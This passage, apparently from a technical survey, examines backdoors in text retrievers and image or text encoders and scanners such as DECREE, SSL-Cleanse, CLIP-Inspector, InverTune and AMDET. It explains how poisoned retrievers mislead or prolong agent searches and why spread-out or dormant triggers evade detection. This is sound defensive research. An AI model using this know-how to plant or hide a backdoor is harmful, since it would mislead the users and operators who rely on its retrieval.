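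In this design, triggered questions can share an answer without sharing a document. Cheng and colleagues wrote passages to fit each question, so questions about a president and a singer could retrieve different texts that both name the same wrong person. Some attacks have even vaguer targets. *Your RAG is Unfair*, by Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, describes a backdoor that connects certain groups of people with social biases instead of connecting a trigger directly with a target.

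### No common destination

An attacker may not care what the retriever returns, as long as it is useless. Xu and colleagues call this the untargeted attack. They trained the retriever to promote an irrelevant passage for each triggered question, and these passages differed from one question to the next. If $d^+$ is a document that contains the needed evidence, it drops out of the results when

$$s(x', d^+) < s_K(x')$$

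where $s_K(x')$ is again the $K$-th highest score among the other documents. It makes no difference to the attacker which $K$ documents have overtaken it. This is the retrieval version of the attack in which Gu and colleagues made a classifier give triggered traffic signs random wrong labels.

Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three triggers: the words "author" and "how" and the symbol "##". On the same two question sets and retrievers as before, adding the trigger to the questions lowered the backdoored model's F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On clean questions, its F1 stayed within 1.92 points of the original retriever's and was sometimes higher. With E5 on HotpotQA and the trigger "author", for example, F1 was 55.5 for the original retriever, 54.0 for the backdoored one on clean questions and 25.6 with the trigger. A defender who compared the two models on ordinary questions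 would probably attribute the 1.5-point difference to normal variation.

The backdoor can also activate when nobody inserts the trigger on purpose. Xu and colleagues tested 90 unmodified questions that already contained the trigger word "author", such as those asking who wrote a book. F1 on these questions was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. The sample is small, but F1 dropped with both retrievers and on both question sets.

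F1 measures the ranking only indirectly, because the agent may still answer correctly by finding the evidence in a later round, ignoring irrelevant passages, or already knowing the answer. A language model can answer many trivia questions from memory, which is probably why F1 on TriviaQA never fell below 46 for questions with an inserted trigger. F1 may therefore understate how often the retriever lost the evidence.

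Xu and colleagues did not train their retriever to push every query towards the same document, so Neural Cleanse has no target to search for, even if the defender has the victim's whole corpus. A scanner could look for displacement instead, but as the example with angles shows, a fairly small displacement can be enough to make the retriever miss the right document.

### A longer search

The last of Xu and colleagues' attacks targets the agent's decision to stop searching. Each round of searching takes computing time and adds text for the language model to read, so an attacker can make a service slower and more expensive by prolonging the search. The backdoored retriever promotes the kind of passage that, in recorded searches, usually led the agent to search again. These passages can be genuine and need not share a subject.

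Xu and colleagues trained three versions of different strength. In the strongest, the trigger raised the average number of search rounds from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. The longest search on HotpotQA took 33 rounds. The text accumulated by the end of the search grew by 81 to 87%, and the time to reach an answer grew by 80 to 126%. Despite the extra searching, the agent's F1 fell by 24 to 29 points.

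Some of this extra searching happens because the agent is given bad evidence. The backdoor that promoted Pavia Cathedral added 0.8 to 1.0 rounds to searches on average, although nobody had trained it to lengthen them. The weakest version of the attack that was meant to lengthen searches added only about 0.4 rounds. An operator who notices that certain questions take unusually long therefore can't tell from this alone what the attacker wanted, or even whether there is an attacker, because a poor retriever might have the same effect.

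This attack's success depends on the encoder, the corpus and the agent together. Xu and colleagues tested it with one agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter language model. A different agent might give up sooner when the results are poor, or answer from memory after the first round. A defender who scans only the retriever has no agent to observe, so they can measure the change in ranking but not the longer search it causes.

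## Can a scanner supply its own classes?

An encoder has no classes, but a defender can make some and then run a scanner much like Neural Cleanse. Researchers have trained classifiers on top of encoders, grouped embeddings into clusters, and searched for triggers that lead to chosen images or texts. They all used triggers in images, so their results may not carry over to text retrievers. A retriever's corpus is also a list of possible targets, though a very long one.

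### Training a classifier on the encoder

The most direct method is to train a small classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan that. The encoder $f$ stays as it is, and the classifier gives class $k$ the score

$$z_k(x) = w_k^\top f(x) + b_k$$

where training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. If the encoder has a backdoor, the classifier may inherit it.

Feng and colleagues tried this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attack target was a photograph of the digit 1 from SVHN, a set of house numbers. They trained one classifier on house numbers, one on STL-10 (another set of animals and vehicles) and one on traffic signs. Then they scanned all three with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to see whether they control the output.

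*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test of two other backdoors, both targeting the class "airplane". SSL-Backdoor uses a patch as its trigger, and CTRL uses a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In both attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to some unlabelled pictures of the target class and lets the victim train the encoder on them.

| Backdoor | Classifier's task | Is the target among the classes? | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
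|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a 1 | House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Image of a 1 | STL-10 | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Image of a 1 | Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| SSL-Backdoor | STL-10 | Yes | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Traffic signs | No | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | STL-10 | Yes | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| CTRL | Traffic signs | No | 1.16 | 0.37 |

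Both scanners missed every backdoor whose target was not among the classes. In Feng and colleagues' encoder, the trigger moves images close to the embedding of the house number. The house-number classifier was trained on many real 1s with embeddings in that area, so it labels embeddings there "1" by a wide margin. The traffic-sign classifier also has to label those embeddings, but none of its training images had an embedding nearby, so its training did not favor any one class there. The triggered images may well lie near a border between classes, where small differences would split them among several labels. Neural Cleanse would then find no class that almost every image reaches with an unusually small trigger.

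Scanners can also miss a backdoor when they have the right class. STL-10 contains airplanes, yet both scanners missed the two airplane backdoors there. This may be partly because these backdoors are fairly weak. One encoder with SSL-Backdoor sent 48% of triggered images to the target on CIFAR-10 and 37% on STL-10, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that work on more than 99%. Even where Neural Cleanse succeeded, its index was only just above the threshold.

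The defender also needs labelled data for the right task, and that data may be private. Training the house-number classifier took Feng and colleagues an hour, compared with about five minutes for the Neural Cleanse scan. For a retriever, the defender would have to invent a task, such as sorting queries by subject, and train a classifier to do it. A backdoor that leads to the passage about Pavia Cathedral might then show up as a shortcut to "architecture", but only if the defender happened to include that subject.

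### Clusters as classes

SSL-Cleanse gets its classes from the encoder's embeddings. The defender runs unlabelled images through the encoder and groups the embeddings into clusters. For each cluster, the defender then searches for a small trigger that moves embeddings into it. The defender still has to choose the number of clusters.

Zheng and colleagues choose this number by trying many values. For each one, they cluster the embeddings with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of $K$ centres. They then compute a silhouette score for each embedding $i$:

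$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from the embedding to the rest of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If these distances are 2 and 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the embedding fits its cluster well, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster.

The next step is to plot the average score against $K$ and look for the bend in the curve, the point farthest from a straight line between its ends. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes, this procedure found only 20 clusters. When Zheng and colleagues averaged each score with those of neighbouring values of $K$, the procedure found 100. Detection accuracy was then 80%, which they describe as a 30% improvement.

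The trigger search resembles that of Neural Cleanse. For cluster $i$, it picks a random image $x_i$ from the cluster and a random image $x_j$ from outside it, puts the trigger on $x_j$, and lowers the loss

$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(A(x_j, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $A$, $m$, $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ mean the same as in Neural Cleanse. The first term pulls the triggered image towards the cluster. A separate search replaces $|m|$ with the trigger's total strength $|m\cdot\Delta|$, because a pattern like CTRL's covers the whole image but changes each pixel only slightly. SSL-Cleanse then calculates Neural Cleanse's anomaly index over all the clusters, once for the sizes and once for the strengths. An unusually small or faint trigger with an index above 2 marks the encoder as backdoored.

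A cluster therefore gives the search a target and the scanner a list and a comparison group. It is less useful for testing whether a trigger has succeeded. If a trigger raises an image's similarity to a member of the cluster from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss improves, but it doesn't show whether the image now belongs to the cluster.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 image encoders, half of them backdoored, covering three training methods and two sets of images. It classified 81.3% correctly, catching 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagging 74 of the 600 clean ones. That false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If 1 in 100 published encoders had a backdoor, a defender who scanned 10,000 would catch 75 of the 100 backdoored ones but also flag about 1,220 clean ones, so fewer than 6% of the flagged encoders would have a backdoor.

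The scanner detected 81% of the encoders backdoored with CTRL and 69% of those backdoored with SSL-Backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed CTRL even when given the correct classes, so measuring the trigger's strength as well as its size probably mattered more here than where the classes came from.

These tests suited clustering in one respect, because the attackers targeted a whole class of images and the images had a clear number of classes. A retriever's attack target may be a single passage. Suppose the passage about Pavia Cathedral falls into a cluster about Italian churches. A trigger that moves queries to that passage also moves them closer to the passages about other churches, so the scanner might still flag the cluster. If the passage fell into a broad cluster about Europe instead, the search would aim at a random member, perhaps a passage on Norwegian fishing, and the trigger would help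 much less. Smaller clusters would presumably help, but they would require more searches.

### Reference images

A defender who suspects a particular target can aim the search straight at it. UNICORN, a scanner by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, was designed to reconstruct many kinds of trigger in classifiers, including colour filters and slight distortions of the image. To apply it to an encoder, the researchers replaced the classification loss with the similarity between the triggered images and one reference image $r$:

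$$\max_{A}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \cos\big(f(A(x)),\, f(r)\big)$$

UNICORN was tested on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with BadEncoder, an attack that makes the embeddings of triggered images match those of a few chosen images. The reference images showed an airplane, a truck and a horse, the same classes that the attacker had used. UNICORN found a patch in the same corner as the real trigger. On classifiers built from the encoder, the reconstructed triggers worked on 97.0% of images on average, and the real ones on 97.9%.

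This shows that trigger inversion works without any classes if the defender knows which target to test. It doesn't show that UNICORN can detect a backdoored encoder, because the experiment included no clean encoders and no wrong references. A wrong reference, such as a picture of a cat, might also have produced a trigger, so the defender would need to know how large or effective such a trigger usually is. To scan an unknown encoder this way, the defender would still need a list of references that included something close to the attacker's choice.

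### Candidate texts

With an image-text model such as CLIP, a list of candidate texts such as "a photo of a mushroom" can serve as the classes.

The scanner of Jindal and colleagues, CLIP-Inspector, searches for a separate trigger for each text on such a list. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which may be unrelated to the candidates. For candidate $c$, it looks for a faint change $\delta$ to the whole image that maximises the average margin

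$$s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\ne c} s_{c'}(x+\delta)$$

where $s_c$ is the image's similarity to the text for $c$. A positive margin means that $c$ beats every other candidate, which is the ranking condition for a retriever that shows one result. For a retriever that shows $K$ results, the scanner would subtract the $K$-th highest competing score instead.

In tests on four datasets with one type of attack, triggers reconstructed using the margin worked on 91% of images, compared with 78% when the search only raised the similarity to the target.

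CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly and took less than an hour to scan 50 candidates, compared with 6 hours for Neural Cleanse. But Jindal and colleagues assume that the defender has a list of possible targets, and they always put the true target on it. In the 40 backdoored models, the backdoor was in a small added network that adjusts the class descriptions to each image, and the encoders were clean. Jindal and colleagues also tested the scanner on three backdoored image encoders, and it identified the target in all three.

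The three mistakes involved models of aircraft, textures and satellite photographs, whose classes are hard to tell apart. Jindal and colleagues say that a backdoor stands out less when the classes are similar. Neighbouring passages in a text corpus are often more alike than two models of aircraft.

At a security conference in 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented a defence that finds the target without searching for a trigger for every text. It looks for a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern $r$ that makes the model misread as many images as possible. If $y$ is the correct class of image $x$, the search maximises the average of

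$$\max_{k\ne y} s_k(x+r) - s_y(x+r)$$

This formula doesn't favour any particular wrong label. But in a backdoored model, the easiest way to make the model misclassify many images at once may be to use the backdoor's shortcut to the attack target. InverTune therefore adds the pattern to ordinary images and picks the label whose share of the predictions increases most.

Sun and colleagues tested six attacks that all made triggered images match texts about mushrooms. They used the 1,000 ImageNet labels as the list. The table gives the two largest increases for each attack, in percentage points.

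| Attack | Increase for "mushroom" | Label in second place | Its increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.23 | Agaric | 2.13 |
| Blended | 61.06 | Doormat | 4.76 |
| BadNet | 39.93 | Echidna | 23.28 |
| SIG | 37.40 | Agaric | 17.59 |
| WaNet | 26.38 | Agaric | 25.99 |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | Pillow | 0.58 |

The true target ranked first every time, although under WaNet it scored only 0.39 points above "agaric", a kind of mushroom. InverTune also ranked both targets at the top when a model contained two backdoors. It failed when the attacker had altered only 0.01% of the training data, but that backdoor worked on just 1.3% of images.

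After identifying the label, InverTune reconstructs a trigger for it and retrains the neurons that respond to that trigger. Sun and colleagues tested the repair on a retrieval task, in which the model finds captions for an image. Before the repair, 96 to 100% of triggered images had a caption about mushrooms among the top ten results, compared with fewer than 2% afterwards.

Sun and colleagues also gave the repair wrong labels on purpose. In the model with BadCLIP, the trigger originally worked on 98.4% of images. It worked on 0.5% after a repair aimed at the real target, "mushroom", and on 1.0% after one aimed at "agaric". It still worked on 49% after a repair aimed at "maillot", a swimsuit, and on 79% after one aimed at "bee". They argue from the agaric result that a close relative can stand in for a target missing from the list. That seems plausible for a topic such as mushrooms. But a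 retriever's target may be a single passage, or any text with grammatical mistakes, and it is unclear what a close relative of either would be.

InverTune is also mainly a repair method. Its search finds a label that gains the most even in a clean model. When Sun and colleagues ran the search on a clean CLIP model, that label changed between runs, for example from "wool" to "desktop computer". They suggest that this inconsistency could help detect backdoors, since the search should keep finding the same label in a backdoored model.

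### Every document as a class

A retriever already has a list of things its queries can reach, namely the documents in its corpus. A defender could take each document's stored embedding as a destination and search for a small change to the queries that brings the document to the top. This would be slow. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face model, and the corpus of Karpukhin and colleagues had 21 million passages. At the same speed, the scan would take

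$$21{,}000{,}000 \times 14.6\ \text{s} = 306{,}600{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 9.7\ \text{years}$$

on one graphics card. SSL-Cleanse needed about 12 seconds per cluster on two cards, which would give about 8 years. These figures are only illustrations, since a search over words may be faster or slower than one over pixels.

The scan would take a lot of compute, but it is feasible. A thousand GPUs could finish it in three and a half days, and stopping early on unpromising passages would shorten that further. The defender could also borrow InverTune's approach by looking for one change that spoils the results of many queries, then counting which documents appear more often. That would replace 21 million searches with one. But a faster scan would not solve the problem, because being in the corpus doesn't make a document a good substitute for a class.

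Passages near the attacker's target also look easy to reach. Suppose a trigger moves every query to within 10 degrees of the target. A passage 5 degrees from the target is then at most 15 degrees from every triggered query, while an unrelated one may be 70 degrees away. The scanner would probably report both the target and its neighbour, much as InverTune almost confused "agaric" with "mushroom". If it reports only a few passages, a person could read them and perhaps recognise the right one, so the extra reports are mostly a nuisance.

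If trigger sizes follow a normal distribution, Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2 flags about 2.3% of clean classes by chance. That is about one false alarm per model with 43 traffic signs, and about 480,000 with 21 million passages. The defender would have to raise the threshold to about 5.3 to expect only one false alarm, and would then miss the backdoored traffic sign, which has an index of 3.65. Some passages will also be naturally easy to reach, which would add false alarms.

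The target may also be missing from the corpus, because an attacker can plan to publish the passage after the scan. Feng and colleagues had the same problem with their traffic-sign classifier, which had a real backdoor that matched no entry on their list. The defender could scan again whenever documents arrive, but if 10,000 new passages arrived each day, each day's passages would take about 41 hours to search on one card.

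Even when the attacker's passages are present, none of them has to act like a target class. Neural Cleanse would look for a single passage that almost every query retrieves. In the grammar attack of Long and colleagues, at least one of the attacker's 10,000 passages appeared in the top five for only 19% of the Natural Questions queries with mistakes, so no single passage can have appeared there for more than 19% of them.

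The untargeted attack of Xu and colleagues spreads the queries even more widely. Let $p_d$ be the share of triggered queries that have document $d$ among their top $K$ results. Each query returns $K$ documents, so

$$\sum_d p_d = K$$

for any retriever, with or without a backdoor. The attack that promotes the Pavia Cathedral passage raises $p_d$ to nearly 1 for that passage, which a scanner could notice. If the untargeted attack makes 1,000 questions each retrieve a different irrelevant passage, $p_d$ is 0.001 for every one of those passages, although the trigger has worked on all 1,000 questions.

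## Can a scanner look for a crowded region instead of a class?

A list of substitute classes helps only if it includes something close to the attack target. DECREE, the scanner that Feng and colleagues built for image encoders, needs no list. It searches for the smallest trigger that gives unrelated images nearly the same embedding, which can be anywhere in the embedding space. A backdoor that moves the embedding of every triggered image towards one target puts those embeddings close together, in what Feng and colleagues call a dense area.

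### The dense area

Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random photographs from CIFAR-10. They did this in a clean encoder and in a backdoored one, with and without the attacker's trigger on the photographs.

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

In the clean encoder, the trigger makes the photographs' embeddings slightly more alike, as one would expect when they all have the same patch in the corner. In the backdoored encoder, the patch outweighs everything else in the picture, so a frog and a lorry get almost the same embedding. The two encoders are hard to tell apart on photographs without the trigger, so a defender has to search for a trigger.

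### The search

DECREE describes a trigger by a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as Neural Cleanse does, and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; |m| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(A(x_p,m,\Delta)),\, f(A(x_q,m,\Delta))\big) > 0.99$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ is a batch of clean images, $A$ applies the trigger and $f$ is the encoder. The double sum covers every pair of images in the batch, including each image paired with itself. Feng and colleagues used batches of 128.

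Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that moves images into a chosen class. DECREE instead searches for one that makes the embeddings of different images similar to one another, so it needs only one search per encoder. That search took 15 to 20 seconds on small image encoders. DECREE counts a trigger as successful when the similarity passes 0.99, rather than checking a classifier's prediction.

DECREE can't judge a trigger's size by comparing it with triggers for other classes, so it divides the trigger's norm by the largest norm possible for an input and flags the encoder if the result is below 10%. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the limit is a norm of about 307. For encoders backdoored with a white square that covered 9.8% of the image, the recovered triggers had an average norm of 114, or 3.7%. Green and purple squares gave about 8%, much closer to the limit.

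The defender doesn't need the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues also used images from a different dataset to separate clean encoders from backdoored ones. In another test, they got almost the same score with 50 images as with 1,000.

### The test on 444 image encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored image encoders and 111 clean ones. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones. Its AUROC was 99.8%.

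All three misses were CLIP encoders whose attack target was a set of captions containing the word "one", such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of the one". DECREE detected 9 of the 12 encoders attacked this way and flagged none of the 12 clean ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Feng and colleagues explain that several captions make a less compact target than a single image does. This can't be the whole explanation, because DECREE detected all 24 encoders attacked using the same caption templates with "priority" and "truck". With a slightly higher limit on the trigger's size, it would have detected the other three as well.

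The test covered only strong backdoors. When the target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose trigger worked at least 99% of the time in a classifier built on them. They also tried three other attacks and report that DECREE missed two, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. For both, the recovered trigger covered about 23% of the image. They attribute the SSL-Backdoor miss to a weak backdoor, which worked on fewer than 10% of images in their test, and the CTRL miss to its trigger, which is not a patch.

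Feng and colleagues also trained encoders to escape DECREE. The average size of the recovered triggers rose to 14%, enough to avoid detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would find it difficult to both escape the scanner and keep a high success rate.

### How close to the target triggered inputs must be

A short calculation shows when a backdoor is certain to produce the similarity that DECREE requires. Let $e_1,\dots,e_N$ be the embeddings of the triggered inputs and $t$ the embedding of the attack target, all scaled to length 1. Suppose every triggered input has a cosine similarity of at least $c$ to the target, where $c$ is positive. If $\bar e$ is the mean of the triggered embeddings, then

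$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_i^\top e_j \;=\; \|\bar e\|^2 \;\ge\; (\bar e^\top t)^2 \;\ge\; c^2$$

Multiplying out $\bar e^\top \bar e$ shows that the average similarity over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector. The first inequality holds because a vector is at least as long as its projection onto any direction. The second holds because $\bar e^\top t$ is an average of numbers that are all at least $c$.

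| Similarity of every input to the target | Largest angle from the target | Guaranteed average similarity between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.25 |

Triggered inputs are therefore guaranteed to reach DECREE's threshold of 0.99 only when every one of them lies within about 6 degrees of the target. If the attacker's trigger also covers less than 10% of the image, the smallest trigger that reaches the threshold must cover less than 10% too. A perfect search would then flag the encoder, but a real one may get stuck on a larger trigger.

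A retrieval attack can work with much looser gathering, because the attacker's document only has to outrank its competitors. Suppose a trigger turns each query's embedding into

$$e_i = 0.7\,t + 0.714\,u_i$$

where $t$ is the attacker's document and $u_i$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the query's own subject, at right angles to $t$. The attacker's document scores 0.7. A genuine document with a similarity of 0.85 to $u_i$ and none to $t$ scores $0.714 \times 0.85 \approx 0.61$. If no other document does better, the attacker's document ranks first for every query. Yet if the queries' subjects are also at right angles to one another, the average similarity between 1,000 triggered queries is only 0.49.

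If an untargeted attack's trigger sends each query to a different irrelevant passage, the queries may have no direction in common. In that case, there is no positive $c$ and the calculation gives no guarantee.

Loosely gathered backdoors also work in practice, at least on images. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues tested one whose trigger worked on 96 to 99% of images in downstream classifiers. The average similarity between triggered images was only 0.34 to 0.46, so by the calculation above, their average similarity to any single direction was at most about 0.68. In one encoder, the trigger raised the average similarity between images only from 0.35 to 0.36 and still worked on 96% of them. A classifier assigns the target class to any embedding on the right side of its boundaries, much as a retriever returns any document that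 scores above its competitors. This result contradicts the conclusion that Feng and colleagues drew from their attempt to escape the scanner.

DECREE may still catch a backdoor whose triggered inputs have a similarity below 0.99, because it need not find the attacker's own trigger, and another small trigger may have a stronger effect. BadEncoder is probably an example. Tao and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.87 to 0.93 between images with its trigger in encoders trained on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues used the same attack on 36 encoders trained on ImageNet, and DECREE caught them all.

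### Later tests of DECREE

Other researchers have tested DECREE on image encoders, with very different results. Some were testing or building defences, as in *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025). Others were presenting new attacks, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) and *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who present a new attack usually want to show that existing scanners miss it, so the failures below are not a fair sample of all backdoors.

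| Source | Backdoor | Flagged by DECREE |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Four older attacks | 40 of 40 encoders |
| Tao and colleagues | Their own attack | 0 of 10 encoders |
| Hou and colleagues | BadEncoder and a patch attack on CLIP | Both attacks |
| Hou and colleagues | CTRL, BadCLIP and the attack from Tao and colleagues | None of the three attacks |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | A patch, blended noise and warping, each in two sizes of CLIP | 6 of 6 encoders |
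| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* | A new attack on two encoders | 0 of 2 encoders |
| *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* | Visual concepts as triggers | 0 of 10 encoders |
| Jin and colleagues | A backdoor that activates after further training | 0 of 10 encoders |

Hou and colleagues argue that the failures occur because DECREE works only on triggers that resemble patches, and only when the triggered images form a tight cluster. The other tests support the second reason better than the first. In *Backdoor Unlearning*, two of the three triggers changed the whole image, one by mixing in noise and the other by warping it slightly. DECREE still recovered triggers covering only 3.6 to 9.2% of the input, compared with 14.7% and 30.1% for the two clean versions of CLIP. A small patch can apparently move images into the tight cluster even when the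 attacker's trigger is not a patch. The attack from Tao and colleagues does use a patch, but DECREE missed it because the triggered images were too spread out.

Tao and colleagues checked this by giving the scanner, DECREE, images chosen to make detection easier. Under their attack, the trigger sends different images to different places within the target class. When the trigger sent at least 80% of the scanner's images to the same place, DECREE caught 9 of the 10 encoders. At 60% it caught 2, and at 40% it caught none. A real defender doesn't know where an unknown trigger would send each image. Sorting clean images into three clusters and scanning each separately was only 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, even though this method assumed the defender knew how many places there were.

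In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion*, the trigger was something visible in the picture, such as a clock, a mirror or a cushion. This is perhaps the nearest image equivalent of a retriever backdoor triggered by a query's topic. SSL-Cleanse, which clusters embeddings, also did badly, detecting 1 of the 10 models.

DECREE missed all ten backdoored models in the test reported by Jin and colleagues. Five were still dormant, and the trigger had almost no effect on them, so a scanner may have had little to find. The other five had been trained further on clean data, after which the trigger worked on 87% of images on average. DECREE also raised no false alarms on 10 clean models, but this isn't evidence of accuracy, because it flagged no models at all. CLIP-Inspector, which runs a search for each text on a list of candidates, flagged all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues backdoored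 with the same method. The comparison is indirect because DECREE was tested on a different type of encoder, but a list of candidate targets may still help when one is available.

When DECREE finds a small trigger, it also provides a target, which is the mean direction of the triggered embeddings. If their average pairwise similarity is 0.99, their average similarity to that mean is about 0.995. The defender of a retriever could look up the documents nearest to the mean, but these may not be the attacker's documents. In one CLIP model from *Backdoor Unlearning*, the attacker's trigger led to "banana", but the trigger that DECREE recovered led to "television", as it also did in clean CLIP.

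### Why text is harder to search

Feng and colleagues left out text triggers. A scanner can make a pixel slightly brighter and use gradients to see whether that helps, but it can't move slightly from "author" toward "how" because words are discrete. The number of possible triggers also grows very quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 one-token triggers and 125 trillion three-token triggers, and the defender doesn't know how many tokens the attacker used.

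Trigger size is also less informative in text than in images. A trigger that covers 3% of an image looks suspicious when clean encoders need one that covers 15%. But a single common word is about as short as a text trigger can be, so its length is weak evidence of whether someone trained the encoder to react to it.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AMDET, a scanner that uses an artificial vector instead of choosing words. AMDET inserts the vector after the encoder has turned each token into numbers but before the encoder processes them together. The vector need not correspond to any word, so the scanner can adjust it gradually, as DECREE adjusts pixels. One vector can also stand in for a trigger of several tokens.

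### What AMDET looks for

AMDET measures crowding inside each text. In a normal sentence, the vectors that the encoder produces for the tokens differ from one another. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes them much more alike. If $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the final vectors of the tokens in a text, the measure is

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

This is DECREE's formula applied to the tokens of one text instead of the images in a batch. The value was typically around 0.8 in 375 texts with triggers, clearly higher than in 375 texts without them.

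This is explained by attention, which a transformer uses to mix information between tokens. Each token receives a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. In a clean encoder, most of the weight goes to a special marker at the start of the text. When a backdoored encoder processes "zzzz a man with glasses", most of the weight goes to the trigger, "zzzz".

A simplified example shows why this makes the tokens alike. Suppose each token receives a share $a$ of the trigger's vector and a share $1-a$ of a vector of its own, and all these vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles. The similarity between any two tokens is then

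$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2}$$

The similarity is 0.5 when half the weight is on the trigger and about 0.99 when 90% is. The effect is less extreme in real encoders because they have many layers, and each layer adds its result to what the token already contained. Wang and colleagues also give a proof, but it assumes attention is more concentrated on the trigger than it normally is on the start marker. Their measurements during training are more direct evidence. As the encoder learned the backdoor, attention moved to the trigger and the tokens became more similar at almost the same time.

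To scan an encoder, AMDET inserts its vector $v$ near the start of about 4,000 ordinary texts. Apart from constant factors, it then minimises the average over these texts of

$$-\,\mathrm{Sim}(P\oplus v) \;+\; \lambda\,\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),\, f(P)\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),\, f_{\mathrm{ref}}(P\oplus v)\big)$$

where $P\oplus v$ is the text $P$ with the vector inserted, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term makes the tokens of each text alike. The second moves the text's embedding away from where it was. The third favours vectors to which the suspect encoder $f$ reacts differently from a reference model $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the official CLIP or an earlier model of the same family that the defender assumes to be clean.

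AMDET flags the encoder if the vector passes three tests on new texts. In at least 99% of the texts, the similarity between tokens must exceed 0.8. In at least 95%, the new embedding must have a negative cosine similarity to the original, meaning the two are more than 90 degrees apart. The third test examines the shape of the loss around the vector, because clean encoders can also contain vectors that pass the first two.

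### Results on 3,600 text encoders

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones that they had trained further on ordinary captions. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long, and the targets were texts or images. All the encoders came from the image-text models CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss), and none was a text retriever.

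Averaged over the models and attacks, AMDET had an F1 score of 89.9%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged models that have a backdoor) with recall (the share of backdoored models that the detector flags). The last column below gives the similarity between the embedding from AMDET's vector and the one from the real trigger.

| Text encoder | Recall | Precision | Similarity to the real trigger's embedding |
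|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | 87–88% | 0.86–0.88 |
| LongCLIP | 95–98% | 88% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | 79–80% | 100% | 0.49–0.51 |

If the clean encoders were divided equally among the three models, these figures mean AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP encoders and none of the SigLIP ones. The false alarm rate may vary, since precision on CLIP was only 76% in the tests that compared settings. A scan took less than six minutes on average on one graphics card.

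On CLIP and LongCLIP, AMDET often roughly recovered the attacker's target without a list of targets. When Wang and colleagues gave the recovered vectors to an image generator, the pictures matched those from the real trigger. A retriever's defender could search the corpus with such a vector and read the nearest documents. On SigLIP, a similarity of about 0.5 would probably give a much vaguer idea of the target.

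The reference model was essential. In a comparison on CLIP, AMDET detected 97% of the backdoored encoders with all three terms in the loss, 49% without the term for similarity between tokens, and none without the reference model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, but does need a trusted, related model. For a retriever trained from an open model, that open model could perhaps be the reference. A retriever trained from scratch might have no related model to use.

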